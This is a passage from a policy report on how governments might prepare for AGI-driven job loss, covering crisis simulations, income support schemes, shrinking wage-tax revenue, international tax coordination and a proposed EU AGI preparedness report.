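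The pandemic was an easier case in some ways. The cause of the layoffs and when they started were clear, most people expected the jobs to come back, and borrowing was unusually cheap in 2020. Job losses from AI could build up over several years without an obvious start or an agreed cause, and they might be permanent. The pandemic suggests that a government can act fast once politicians agree there is an emergency, but in an AGI crisis, reaching that agreement may take longer than sending the payments.

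### Public trust and control of AI companies

If governments respond slowly, businesses and civil society might be able to do some of the work. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) examine what these groups could do in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, drawing on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research. They argue that governments are unlikely to manage the risks in time on their own, because private firms do most of the frontier research, technology moves faster than regulation, and much of the impact falls outside direct state control.

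To support workers, they suggest that employers, unions, charities and professional bodies plan for job transitions, pay for retraining and redeployment, and help local communities withstand shocks. These organisations could also give people credible information about AI's risks and benefits. That seems sensible, since a nurse who wants to know whether her job is safe is more likely to believe her professional body than an AI company.

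Competition discourages insurers from finding new work for their claims staff. An insurer that spends 3% of its payroll on this has higher costs than a rival that simply dismisses its staff, and the harder the two compete, the less either can afford to spend. Cibralic and colleagues look for actions that are feasible under existing law and market conditions. This makes their proposals quick to start, but it rules out the obvious solution, a law that makes every insurer contribute.

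Their proposals for AI developers include separate risk departments, formal routes for escalating concerns, and written safety cases, which set out the evidence that a system is safe. Large customers, investors and insurers could reward companies that do this well. Such measures might prevent accidents, but they would do little about job loss, because a system could pass every safety check and still replace ten thousand clerks.

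Cibralic and colleagues want even small firms that use AI to keep an inventory of what they use it for and to name an executive responsible for it. Although this is one of the more modest suggestions and is meant as risk management, it may be the most useful for economic planning. If firms also sent the inventories to a statistical office, the government would learn which tasks AI is taking over well before the change showed up in national employment data.

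### A crisis during a boom

The Windfall Trust, which helped the IMF with its scenarios, tested a less dramatic crisis in June 2026. Its "Paper Prosperity" simulation brought more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy to the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. They discussed a United States in 2030 where the growth rate has nearly doubled but underemployment has risen from 8% to 14%, according to the trust's *Brief #13*.

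The broadest official US measure of underemployment counts the unemployed, people who want a job but have stopped looking, and part-timers who want full-time work. It has recently been close to 8%, the scenario's starting point. A rise of six percentage points, to 14%, would add about ten million people. In 2013, when the measure averaged about 14%, the ordinary unemployment rate was a little over 7%. If normal growth is about 2%, these figures allow a rough comparison between the simulation and Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

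| Scenario for 2030 | GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Paper Prosperity | nearly 4% | roughly 7% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 11.9% |

Paper Prosperity has slower growth than the substantial scenario but considerably worse unemployment. It is closer to Korinek and colleagues' case of so-so automation. In a normal recession, output, profits and employment fall together, so politicians of all parties can see that something is wrong. In Paper Prosperity, a minister would have to ask for emergency spending while the economy was growing almost twice as fast as before, and an automatic programme triggered by a fall in GDP would not start.

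Officials would also disagree about the cause, as economists already do. According to the Windfall Trust's brief, employers blamed AI for about 40% of layoffs in May 2026, compared with 4.5% in 2025. These figures are hard to interpret, because a company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Total employment still grew in May 2026. Furman judged AI's overall effect on jobs to be "small to zero", while the labour economist David Autor expected effects within five to ten years and warned that institutions were unprepared.

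The Trust is not a neutral organiser. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes its aim as building a global social safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. Such a safety net looks most attractive in a future with plenty of money and too few jobs. That doesn't make the scenario implausible, but it means the IMF exercise and Paper Prosperity are not fully independent of each other. The Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, a guide to policy options, also states that no clear playbook exists for large-scale economic disruption.

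A follow-up workshop in July used a different method. The Trust and Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil society, invited 46 leaders from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organisations. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how they mapped two very different futures and worked backwards to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. This corrects for a weakness of crisis games, which is that people who have just spent two hours on one emergency tend to recommend whatever would help with it. If they also have to plan for a future in which the emergency never happens, they are more likely to drop the expensive measures and keep the ones worth taking either way.

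### How much the players' agreement is worth

The warnings about job loss in nearly every RAND game were responses to scenarios about severe disruption from AI, so they shouldn't be treated as forecasts. Suppose an official believes there is a 20% chance of mass job loss within five years. Players given a scenario of severe disruption would warn about job loss whether the true chance was 20% or 2%, so their warnings give the official no reason to change the estimate. Girven rightly describes the aim of the games as "not prediction but preparedness".

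Games are better evidence about what a government lacks. For example, 13 experienced players, including former Treasury officials, might be unable to name any legal power to pay displaced workers within a month. If there were a 10% chance that all of them would miss a power that existed, an observer who started out at 50–50 on whether it exists should now be about 91% confident that it doesn't. The game is useful because it prompts someone to ask a government lawyer, who could settle the question in an afternoon.

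Games can also expose disagreements that officials didn't know they had. A labour ministry and a finance ministry might both support "help for displaced workers" for years and discover only in a simulated crisis that one means retraining and the other means cash payments.

It is much harder to infer how real governments would behave. Players may be bolder than real ministers, because a player who recommends a $500 billion programme doesn't have to get it through Congress or defend it at an election. They may also be more confused, because real ministers have staff, lawyers and usually more than two hours.

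The people who run the games usually interpret them too. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions, held over four years, of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible AI futures. The facilitators repeatedly saw that races to build AI were destabilising and that corporate and national interests were difficult to align. Experienced facilitators notice things that would be missing from a transcript, but they can't easily tell whether a pattern comes from the real world, the players or the rules of the game.

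An experiment could separate these. RAND could, for example, give 13 groups a ready-made plan for emergency payments and leave another 13 to improvise. If ten of the groups with a plan reached agreement in time, compared with four of those without one, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. That result would be much better evidence for playbooks than the fact that players asked for them, though it still wouldn't prove that the plan would work in Washington.

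### What an American table leaves out

In RAND's standard format, every player takes a role in the US government, and the players were probably mostly American. Both Windfall Trust workshops took place in Washington. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* includes international partners among the people the games are meant to prepare, but preparing foreign officials for a crisis is different from having them represent foreign governments in the game.

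This makes the games weak evidence for joint planning. When a simulated American committee recommends working with allies, nobody in the room can refuse, ask for money or question whether Washington will keep its promises, so cooperation looks easier than it would be.

The format may also hide some of the reasons to cooperate. If American firms replaced their call centres in Manila with AI, an American committee might never discuss the resulting crisis. A committee in Manila would start with it and quickly find that many of the important decisions were being made abroad.

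Other exercises fill only part of the gap. Canada's 2025 exercise drew participants from government, academia and business but dealt with security, and CIGI calls the findings preliminary. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent competing states and companies, so they have to negotiate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. That conclusion doesn't readily apply to economic policy, because governments might cooperate to avoid a catastrophe and still refuse to share tax revenue.

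The RAND games also cannot establish that the economic effect will be large enough to justify joint planning, because their scenario assumes a large effect. A government could prepare most of what it would need to cope with sudden job loss, such as payment systems and emergency legislation, on its own. Technical verification is an exception. If an AI company claims that its system can replace accountants, the Canadian, Philippine and US governments all need to know whether that is true, and it would be wasteful for each to build its own testing centre. Smaller countries might not get enough access to the system to test it at all.

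A better test of joint planning would include finance ministries from several countries, each with its own budget and private instructions. The United States could play alongside the Philippines, which exports office work, and Ireland, which depends heavily on corporate tax from American technology companies. The organisers could ask them to agree on something narrow, such as sharing layoff data or test results on new models, and then on something harder, such as a common tax. If they managed the first but not the second, real negotiators would have a better idea of where to start.

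## Income support and the taxes to pay for it

Emergency laws can get money to displaced workers quickly. If the jobs don't come back, a government also has to decide how much to pay, to whom, and which tax will cover the cost. Google DeepMind has published two assessments of the options, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. One is a paper that covers 24 labour, welfare and tax measures. Its main recommendation is a *negative income tax*, supported by targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people below an income threshold and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. No country yet has a full national version. The other, an essay by Jacobs and Imas (2026) for the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies.

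### How DeepMind compared the policies

The paper covers levels of disruption from mild shocks, in which workers need some time to change jobs, to a theoretical limit at which the economy no longer needs human labour. AI agents did the evaluating. Methods of this kind usually give several copies of a language model different roles or criteria, have each one score every policy, and then combine the scores. Jacobs and Imas organise their essay around four criteria:

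- agency and democratic empowerment
- welfare and resilience
- feasibility and implementation
- durability across scenarios

Automation makes very large comparisons practical. Scoring 24 measures on four criteria at, say, five levels of disruption takes 480 judgments, more than most human panels would be willing to make. Researchers can also change an assumption and rerun the whole evaluation the same afternoon to see how much the ranking depends on it.

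Agreement among the agents is much weaker evidence than agreement among people, because copies of a model learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* agents are worth only

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, a hundred agents are worth about 1.7. If economists have written too favourably about negative income taxes, all hundred will probably repeat the error. The method can therefore tell a ministry which policies look good given what economists already believe. It can't find out how people would behave in an economy that nobody has seen.

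The researchers call their recommended strategy "least regret". In decision theory, a policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best available policy in the same circumstances. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores below, out of ten, are invented to illustrate this.

| | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | No paid work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
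| Retraining | 8 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Generous basic income | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

The negative income tax wins even though it comes first in only one column, because it is never far behind the best option in the others. But the rule does not depend on how likely each column is. A planner who thought there was a 95% chance of mild disruption would do better to choose retraining.

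Google sells AI, so it also has an interest in the result. General taxation could fund a negative income tax, spreading the cost over everybody, whereas a tax on AI use would fall on Google and its customers. The DeepMind Institute has close ties to the company. Its directors, Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, are all senior figures at Google or its AI lab, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). If the agents run on Google's own models, Google's interest could also influence the result through the models' training.

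None of this shows that the recommendation is wrong. Milton Friedman popularised the negative income tax in 1962, long before any AI company existed, and the heads of rival companies have proposed taxes they themselves would have to pay. An outside group could test for bias fairly easily by repeating the evaluation with another company's models and different weights on the criteria.

Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* objects more broadly that redistribution plans offered by AI labs cannot work at all. It argues that the people affected usually have to extract a social contract from the powerful, and that nobody yet knows what an economy with AGI would look like. This seems a good reason for unions and voters to write their own plans, but it is little help in judging whether a negative income tax would be one of the better ones.

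### A negative income tax for one household

Suppose an accountant earns $70,000, their partner earns $20,000, and the government guarantees couples who live together $24,000 a year. The payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar the couple earns, so it stops when their earnings reach $48,000.

| | Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their jobs | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
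| The accountant loses her job | $20,000 | $14,000 | $34,000 |
| She takes a job at $25,000 | $45,000 | $1,500 | $46,500 |
| Neither has a job | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The couple are $12,500 better off when she takes the $25,000 job, so she has some reason to take it. That incentive would be weaker if other taxes took another 15% of her wages, leaving her 35 cents of each extra dollar. Reducing the payment by only 25 cents for each extra dollar earned would let her keep more, but couples earning up to $96,000 would then receive payments, and this couple would have qualified even before the layoff.

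The scheme suits uncertainty about AGI because spending rises as earnings fall, without a new law or an official having to decide whether AGI has arrived or whether AI caused a particular layoff. If 80 of 100 households earn $90,000 and the other 20 earn $20,000, the payments cost $280,000 a year, or 3.7% of total earnings. If 15 of the better-off households drop to $20,000, the cost rises to $490,000 and total earnings fall, so the scheme costs 7.5% of earnings. If nobody had paid work, every household would receive the full guarantee and there would be no earnings to tax. A negative income tax can therefore respond automatically to almost any level of job loss, but only if a large part of its funding comes from something other than wages.

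Paying people quickly is another difficulty. A tax office that works from last year's return would see a household earning $90,000 and pay nothing. Britain avoids this with Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people, by using the pay figures that employers report each payday. The payment is also too small to maintain the accountant's standard of living. Her household's income falls by 62%, which probably means missed mortgage payments and losses for her bank.

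The United States ran four experiments with income support between 1968 and 1982, and Canada ran one in Manitoba. Recipients worked somewhat less, especially married women, although later re-estimates found smaller effects. More recent European experiments with similar payments mostly found better mental health and wellbeing and no significant effect on work. All of these experiments took place in economies with plenty of jobs. If AI had already removed the jobs, it would matter much less that payments discourage some people from working.

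### How different is a universal basic income?

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whatever they earn. How much it differs from a negative income tax depends on the taxes that go with it, though it sounds far more generous. With a basic income of $24,000 and an extra 50% tax on the first $48,000 of earnings, the couple would pay $10,000 in extra tax if they earned $20,000, leaving them with $34,000. If they earned $90,000, they would pay $24,000 in extra tax, leaving them with $90,000. These are the same totals as in the table.

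The Adam Smith Institute's *Basic income and AI-induced unemployment* describes a means-tested benefit as an unconditional payment combined with a very high tax rate that only claimants face. Few British voters would accept a rise in the main rate of National Insurance from 12% to 55%, yet Universal Credit imposes something close to this on its claimants. The institute, a free-market think tank, considers a basic income much cheaper to administer, but would introduce one only while abolishing much of the existing benefit system over five to ten years.

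The sums that pass through the government are very different, though. Paying $12,000 to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or about 60% of federal revenue in 2025. Most of that money would return to the government in tax, but a legislature would still have to vote for the whole amount. The advantage is that the accountant would keep receiving her payment in the month she lost her job, without applying for anything.

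Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund one of the largest trials of unconditional cash, which gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. In May 2026 Altman said he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough, as Knight reported in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026). He now favours giving citizens a stake in AI's wealth or a share of computing power.

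Cash doesn't replace everything people get from a job. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief by researchers who have evaluated several pilots, compares basic income with a job guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who wants it. The brief treats individual autonomy as central to judging either policy. One of the pilots guaranteed jobs to long-term unemployed people near Vienna, and participants gained social contact and a structure to their day as well as income. It is much harder to say whether a guaranteed job would still feel worthwhile if a machine could do it for almost nothing.

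### Insurance against a worse job

When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, wage insurance pays part of the difference. If it covered half the accountant's loss, up to $10,000 a year, she would receive the full $10,000 after moving from a $70,000 job to a $25,000 one. Her household would have $55,000, compared with $46,500 under the negative income tax. But wage insurance would pay her nothing until she found a new job.

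The evidence for wage insurance is encouraging. An American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign competition paid half of their lost wages for up to two years. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the extra tax they paid roughly covered the cost. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* also calls the evidence promising, but cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession. Wage insurance may therefore help least during recessions, when new jobs are scarcest and people most need support.

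Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports wage insurance along with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, according to Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). The tax incentives can be very wasteful. If the government pays $5,000 for each of 100 jobs, and only ten would otherwise have been lost, it spends $50,000 for every job it saves. Litan, of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, proposes a variation on wage insurance and estimates its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

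### What retraining has achieved

Retraining is the most popular answer among politicians, but its record is mixed. In 2018 the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber compared more than 200 evaluations of programmes to help people into work. Average effects on employment were close to zero in the first year after a programme ended and more positive after two or three years, especially for training. A large randomised study of American federal job services found no rise in earnings over 30 months from access to training funds, although intensive help from job counsellors did raise earnings.

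"Sectoral" programmes do much better. They work with local employers, select suitable applicants and train them for jobs that are already vacant. In randomised trials, several of these programmes raised participants' earnings by 14–39% in the following year. They succeed partly because their organisers can predict which jobs will need people, and AI makes that uncertain. They are also small and selective, so the results might not hold for a million redundant office workers competing for the same vacancies.

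Many American economists think waiting to find out is the greater danger. In November 2026 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grant-making organisation, published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*. The programme accepts that nobody knows how fast or how large the job losses will be, but holds that this is no excuse for not passing policies that can help workers today. Because it starts from workers who need help now, rather than from the whole range of possible futures (including one without paid work) as the DeepMind paper does, it is easier to justify if AGI arrives late.

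The two approaches could be combined. A payment that starts automatically gives the accountant something to live on, and a good training programme or job counsellor might shorten the time she needs it. She would still have no claim on the profits of the company whose system replaced her.

### Public stakes in AI companies

A government could instead own shares in AI companies, or in companies generally, and pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI has proposed such payments, which would reach people with no money in financial markets, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. OpenAI also suggested trials of a 32-hour working week without a pay cut. Critics at Tech Policy Press called OpenAI's document a "policymercial" because parts of it read like product pitches.

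Like Norway's investment fund, these shares would give the state part of what workers lost. But to pay every American adult $12,000 a year out of a 4% return, a fund would need $80 trillion, more than the whole US stock market was worth at the end of 2025. A fund that owned a tenth of the market could pay each adult about $1,000 a year.

How the state gets the shares also matters. If it buys them at the market price, it has to tax or borrow first, and it gains only if the shares do better than investors already expect. If it makes companies hand them over, it is in effect taxing the companies' owners.

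There is also a political argument for ownership. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho's comparison of proposals for universal redistribution, raises the concern that basic income leaves citizens dependent on the state. People who own shares have property, while those who receive a payment depend on the next government to continue it. A government-controlled fund offers only part of this protection, since a later parliament could raid it. Individual accounts would be safer from politicians, but some owners would sell their shares early.

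### What happens to federal revenue

All of these schemes except self-financing wage insurance need money, and the usual source, taxes on labour, would be shrinking. Those taxes provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's RAND brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (November 2026). The brief estimates that AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. The hardest hit would be lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals, who pay a lot of tax.

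Other sources give higher shares. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts labour's contribution at about three-quarters, and Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* puts it at around 84%, compared with 42% in Britain. The American figures differ mostly in how they classify the individual income tax, which brings in nearly half of federal revenue. The 84% figure counts all of it as a tax on workers, but some falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so two-thirds is probably closer to the truth. Britain's share is lower partly because it has a large value-added tax (VAT), while the United States has none.

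RAND's framework sets out four scenarios, based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. To see why both factors matter, suppose AI that costs 10 to run replaces work that paid 100. Labour income is taxed at 40% and corporate profit at 21%. Workers who find new jobs earn 70. The table shows the change in tax revenue.

| | Workers find new jobs | Workers don't find new jobs |
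|---|---|---|
| AI at monopoly prices | +7 | −21 |
| AI at cost | −12 | −40 |

In the top right corner, the government loses 40 in tax on wages and collects 19 on the supplier's profit of 90. In the bottom right corner, it collects nothing on profits, because competition has forced suppliers to pass the whole saving on to customers. Cheap AI is better for customers and for countries that import it, but worse for a treasury that depends on taxing income.

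RAND researchers Price and Suresh (2026) reached similar conclusions using a budget model in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. They studied both the complete replacement of human labour and a transition in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce. They found that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. Even if displaced workers eventually found jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. If AI were cheap, falling prices could reduce tax receipts further while the government still owed the same number of dollars.

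Federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion in 2025. As a rough estimate, if AI displaced 10% of hours at average pay, nobody found new work and AI companies made no profit, the government would lose about 7% of that revenue, or $350 billion a year. If AI instead displaced 15% of hours, and the affected workers earned twice the average, the loss would be about 20%, or just over $1 trillion a year. For comparison, federal revenue fell by 18% between 2007 and 2009, but then recovered.

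Faster growth would help the public finances less than in earlier booms. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale in which an AI boom improves the public finances by less than one might expect, because labour's share of income falls. That shift limits revenue because the top US federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains.

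These headline rates are slightly misleading because the total tax on profit depends on who owns the shares. If a company pays 21% on its profit and distributes the rest to a shareholder who pays 23.8%, the combined rate is almost 40%, close to the top rate on wages. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which own many of the shares, pay little or no tax on them. If only a quarter of shareholders paid the second tax, the combined rate would average about 26%. Congress could therefore close part of the gap with wages by taxing more shareholders, without raising any rate.

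### Which taxes could replace it

Wenger's brief groups RAND's options into reforms that raise the demand for human labour and revenue sources that don't depend on wages. Price and Suresh suggest shifting towards corporate and excise taxes and stopping companies from avoiding tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. They would also consider regulation, a special tax or even nationalisation if a few firms made enormous profits. ITEP, a progressive American tax research group, wants Congress to start with existing proposals to strengthen income and corporate taxes, including making wealthy shareholders pay at least as high a rate as other people pay on their wages. It would support these reforms even without AI.

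Higher taxes on profit could discourage the investment that makes the country richer. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore distinguish the *normal return*, the least an investor needs to make a project worthwhile, from *economic rent*, any profit above that. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and investors need a return of 8. If it earns 20, the rent is 12, and a 50% tax on that rent takes 6. Investors keep 14, so they still build it. If another data centre earns exactly 8, a 50% tax on its whole profit leaves 4, which is too little for investors to build it.

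Taxing only the profit above the return an investor would have accepted is a sound principle, but a tax inspector can't observe that return. AI companies will say, with some justification, that large profits on one model have to pay for several failures. A government can come fairly close to such a tax by letting companies deduct investment immediately and taxing what remains. It would then collect little while companies were building quickly, which may be when it needs to support displaced workers.

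Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing most consumption at a uniform rate. A consumption tax applies to spending whether the money came from wages or shares, and a VAT does not normally penalise investment. On its own, the tax would take a larger share of income from the accountant's household than from a rich household that saves. Paying out part of the revenue through a negative income tax would more than offset this for poor households.

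Barhoumi and colleagues at the IMF advise against "robot taxes", which charge firms for replacing workers with machines. The usual economic objections are that these taxes discourage useful investment and are hard to define. For example, a tax on layoffs would charge a firm that dismisses ten clerks and buys an AI service, but not a new firm that used AI from the start and never hired clerks.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI by use instead, with a surcharge at the point of sale each time a customer runs a model. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. The surcharge would apply to the new firm as well as the old one, and a government could charge it on sales to its own residents even if the supplier were abroad.

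The rate of a token tax would be difficult to set. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99%. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% when the price is $10, but 1,000% if the price drops to 10 cents. A tax set as a percentage avoids this problem but raises very little when AI is cheap. A company that runs an open model on its own computers buys no tokens, so the tax might mostly lead companies to run AI on computers they own.

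### Why one country struggles to tax AI profits alone

AI profits are especially easy to move abroad. An AI company can serve customers around the world from a few data centres and choose where to register the ownership of its models. The profits go with that ownership, which is much easier to move than the data centres.

Suppose an AI company makes a profit of 200 and splits it equally between two countries that both tax profits at 20%. Each collects 20. If one country cuts its rate to 12%, the company moves all its profit there. The table gives the revenue of the first country, then the second.

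| | Second country charges 20% | Second country charges 12% |
|---|---|---|
| First country charges 20% | 20, 20 | 0, 24 |
| First country charges 12% | 24, 0 | 12, 12 |

Each country does better with the lower rate whatever the other does, so both end up with 12 when they could have had 20. Either could then undercut the other again. A minimum rate of 15% limits these losses. If a country charged only 12%, the other could collect the missing three points, so the company would gain nothing by moving its profit to get a rate below 15%. Competition would then leave the two countries with 15 each, less than the original 20 but more than they would get without an agreement.

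The example leaves out the countries where the customers are. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office. If a Philippine insurer replaces its claims staff with an American AI service that has no office in the Philippines, a minimum tax on profits won't give the Philippines a share of the American company's profits. An agreement about where companies pay tax would help countries like the Philippines more than an agreement about the rate.

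The case for joint planning is stronger for tax than for income support. A country can run a negative income tax, wage insurance or a job counselling service on its own, and it can tax consumption at home. But to pay for these programmes with a large share of AI profits, it needs cooperation from the countries where AI companies are based or book their profits. Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* reports that the Brookings researchers consider international coordination crucial.

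### The minimum tax and the UN talks

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a 15% minimum tax on multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The OECD and the G20 group of large economies organised the talks. European Union countries, Britain, Japan and others began to apply the tax in 2024. The United States withdrew its support in January 2025, when President Trump declared that the deal had no force there. A year later, the countries in the talks agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the main cross-border rules, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Other governments can still charge a domestic minimum tax on profits that American companies book in their territory.

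The exemption weakens the system as it applies to AI, because most leading AI companies are American. A separate part of the 2021 deal would have let countries where the largest multinationals have customers tax some of those companies' profits. It has stalled, mainly because it needs American agreement. Some countries have instead introduced taxes on digital companies' local sales, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

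Developing countries, led by the African group, have taken the question to the United Nations, where they have more votes. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to nine to approve terms for negotiating a tax convention. The United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Israel and Argentina voted against, and EU members abstained. The American delegation walked out of the negotiations in February 2025. The remaining governments are due to finish the convention and two protocols in 2027, including one on taxing services sold across borders.

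That protocol could matter more to the Philippines than the minimum tax. If it let a customer's country withhold, say, 10% of payments to foreign AI suppliers, an insurer that paid 40 for an AI service would send 4 to the tax office in Manila. This would be far less than the wage tax on the jobs the service replaced, and a supplier with little competition might simply raise its price to cover the tax. If the United States didn't join, the protocol also couldn't override existing American tax treaties, so the countries that buy the most AI from American companies would still have to negotiate with Washington.

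## Europe's proposed AGI Preparedness Report

The European Union is an obvious place to try joint planning for AGI because its members have already accepted common laws on many subjects, whereas governments can walk out of the UN tax talks. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, commission an official "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally delivered within six months. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published the proposal in December 2025, with co-authors at several universities. It draws on about 300 sources, but the core review covers only publications in English, an odd limit for a study of 27 countries with 24 official languages.

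### Why they expect AGI between 2030 and 2040

Negele and colleagues consider AGI between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, plausible enough to plan for, though they don't forecast it. They start from existing predictions, which vary widely. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance of human-level machine intelligence by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s. In late 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, under a demanding definition that includes robotics. An older review of mathematical models put the chance at only 8% by 2030 and 27% by 2050.

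They then ask whether anything would clearly stop progress before AGI. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. Together these increase "effective" computing power roughly fifteenfold a year. AI companies had used most of the good text on the internet by late 2024, but models can now also learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Electricity is a harder constraint, since AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity. Negele and colleagues expect this constraint to slow growth at most.

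This is a good argument that AI will keep improving, but a weaker one that it will become AGI. More computing power doesn't guarantee that a model will learn what an experienced accountant knows but has never written down.

Some of the evidence is out of date because the research stopped in November 2025. Negele and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which would bring month-long tasks within reach by 2031. In December 2026, AI agents often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day. Going from one working day to a working month of about 21 days takes 4.4 doublings, or 31 months, so the same trend now points to mid-2029. Forecasters still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

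### What Europe could lose

AGI could shift economic power because countries that have it might grow much faster than countries that don't. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 10% a year while the other grows at 2%, the first will be more than twice as large after ten years. Negele and colleagues also expect the countries that produce AGI to gain leverage, since they could decide who else gets access and on what terms. But they acknowledge that economists disagree widely about how much growth to expect. If Acemoglu's estimate of 1.1–1.6% of extra GDP over ten years is right, economic power would hardly shift.

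The military argument is that AGI could run large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons and decoys, improve logistics and speed up weapons research. Some analysts compare the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition quickly overwhelmed one of the world's largest armies. Critics reply that Iraq's army was also badly trained and led. Negele and colleagues say that sudden military advantages from new technology have been rare, and don't treat either shift as inevitable.

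A finance ministry would have to fund the measures that each argument supports from the same budget. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, president of the Eurogroup (the euro area's finance ministers), warned in September 2026 that governments would have less and less room to spend as defence, ageing and climate change added pressure, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurogroup sets goals amid economic hurdles of inflation, ageing and AI* (2026).

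### Europe's position in AI

Negele and colleagues put the best European models six to twelve months behind the leaders. The inputs needed to catch up are also scarce.

| | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI supercomputing power | 5% | 75% | 14% |
| Notable AI models released in 2024 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Where top AI researchers worked in 2022 | 8% | over half | 12% |

The European figures exclude Britain. EU start-ups attracted only about 6% of the world's venture funding for AI in the first half of 2024. In the EU, industrial electricity cost more than two and a half times as much as in the United States in 2023, and approval for a new data centre takes about four years on average.

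The first row is less precise than it looks because the data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers and overrepresent government machines. Europe has built several government machines, so its true share may be even lower. The Commission hopes to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but American capacity may triple between 2023 and 2027, so Europe's share may not rise.

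Europe's adoption of AI is less of a weakness. In 2024, 13.5% of EU firms used AI, with national shares ranging from 4% in Romania to 24% in Denmark. In a McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents in Europe and 82% in North America said their organisation used AI for at least one purpose. Data on the use of Anthropic's models show the United States clearly ahead, though they cover only one supplier.

European governments also know too little about the most advanced systems. The EU's AI Office can require AI companies to provide information, which few other bodies can do, and the Centre for Future Generations calls the office comparatively well staffed. But its starting budget was €46 million, less than half that of its British counterpart, and it has no mandate for defence or national security. France has combined existing institutes into a national body for testing AI, while Germany has no equivalent.

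An episode in 2026 supports this criticism. The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos …* reports that euro-area finance ministers demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos model after discovering that no EU institution could see what it was finding. If ministers had to ask an American company for access during a cybersecurity scare, they would probably have to ask again to learn which jobs its next model could replace.

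This is also one of the cheapest weaknesses to fix together. Matching the British institute's initial £100 million in every member state would cost about €3 billion, compared with €113 million for one shared institute. But a single institute would have to share its findings, some of which would be sensitive, with all 27 governments.

Europe has some bargaining power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and AI companies want access to the EU's 440 million consumers. But ASML depends on American technology, and Europe depends on the United States for defence and cloud computing. Threatening to withhold ASML's machines could therefore do Europe more harm than good.

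### What the official report would have to answer

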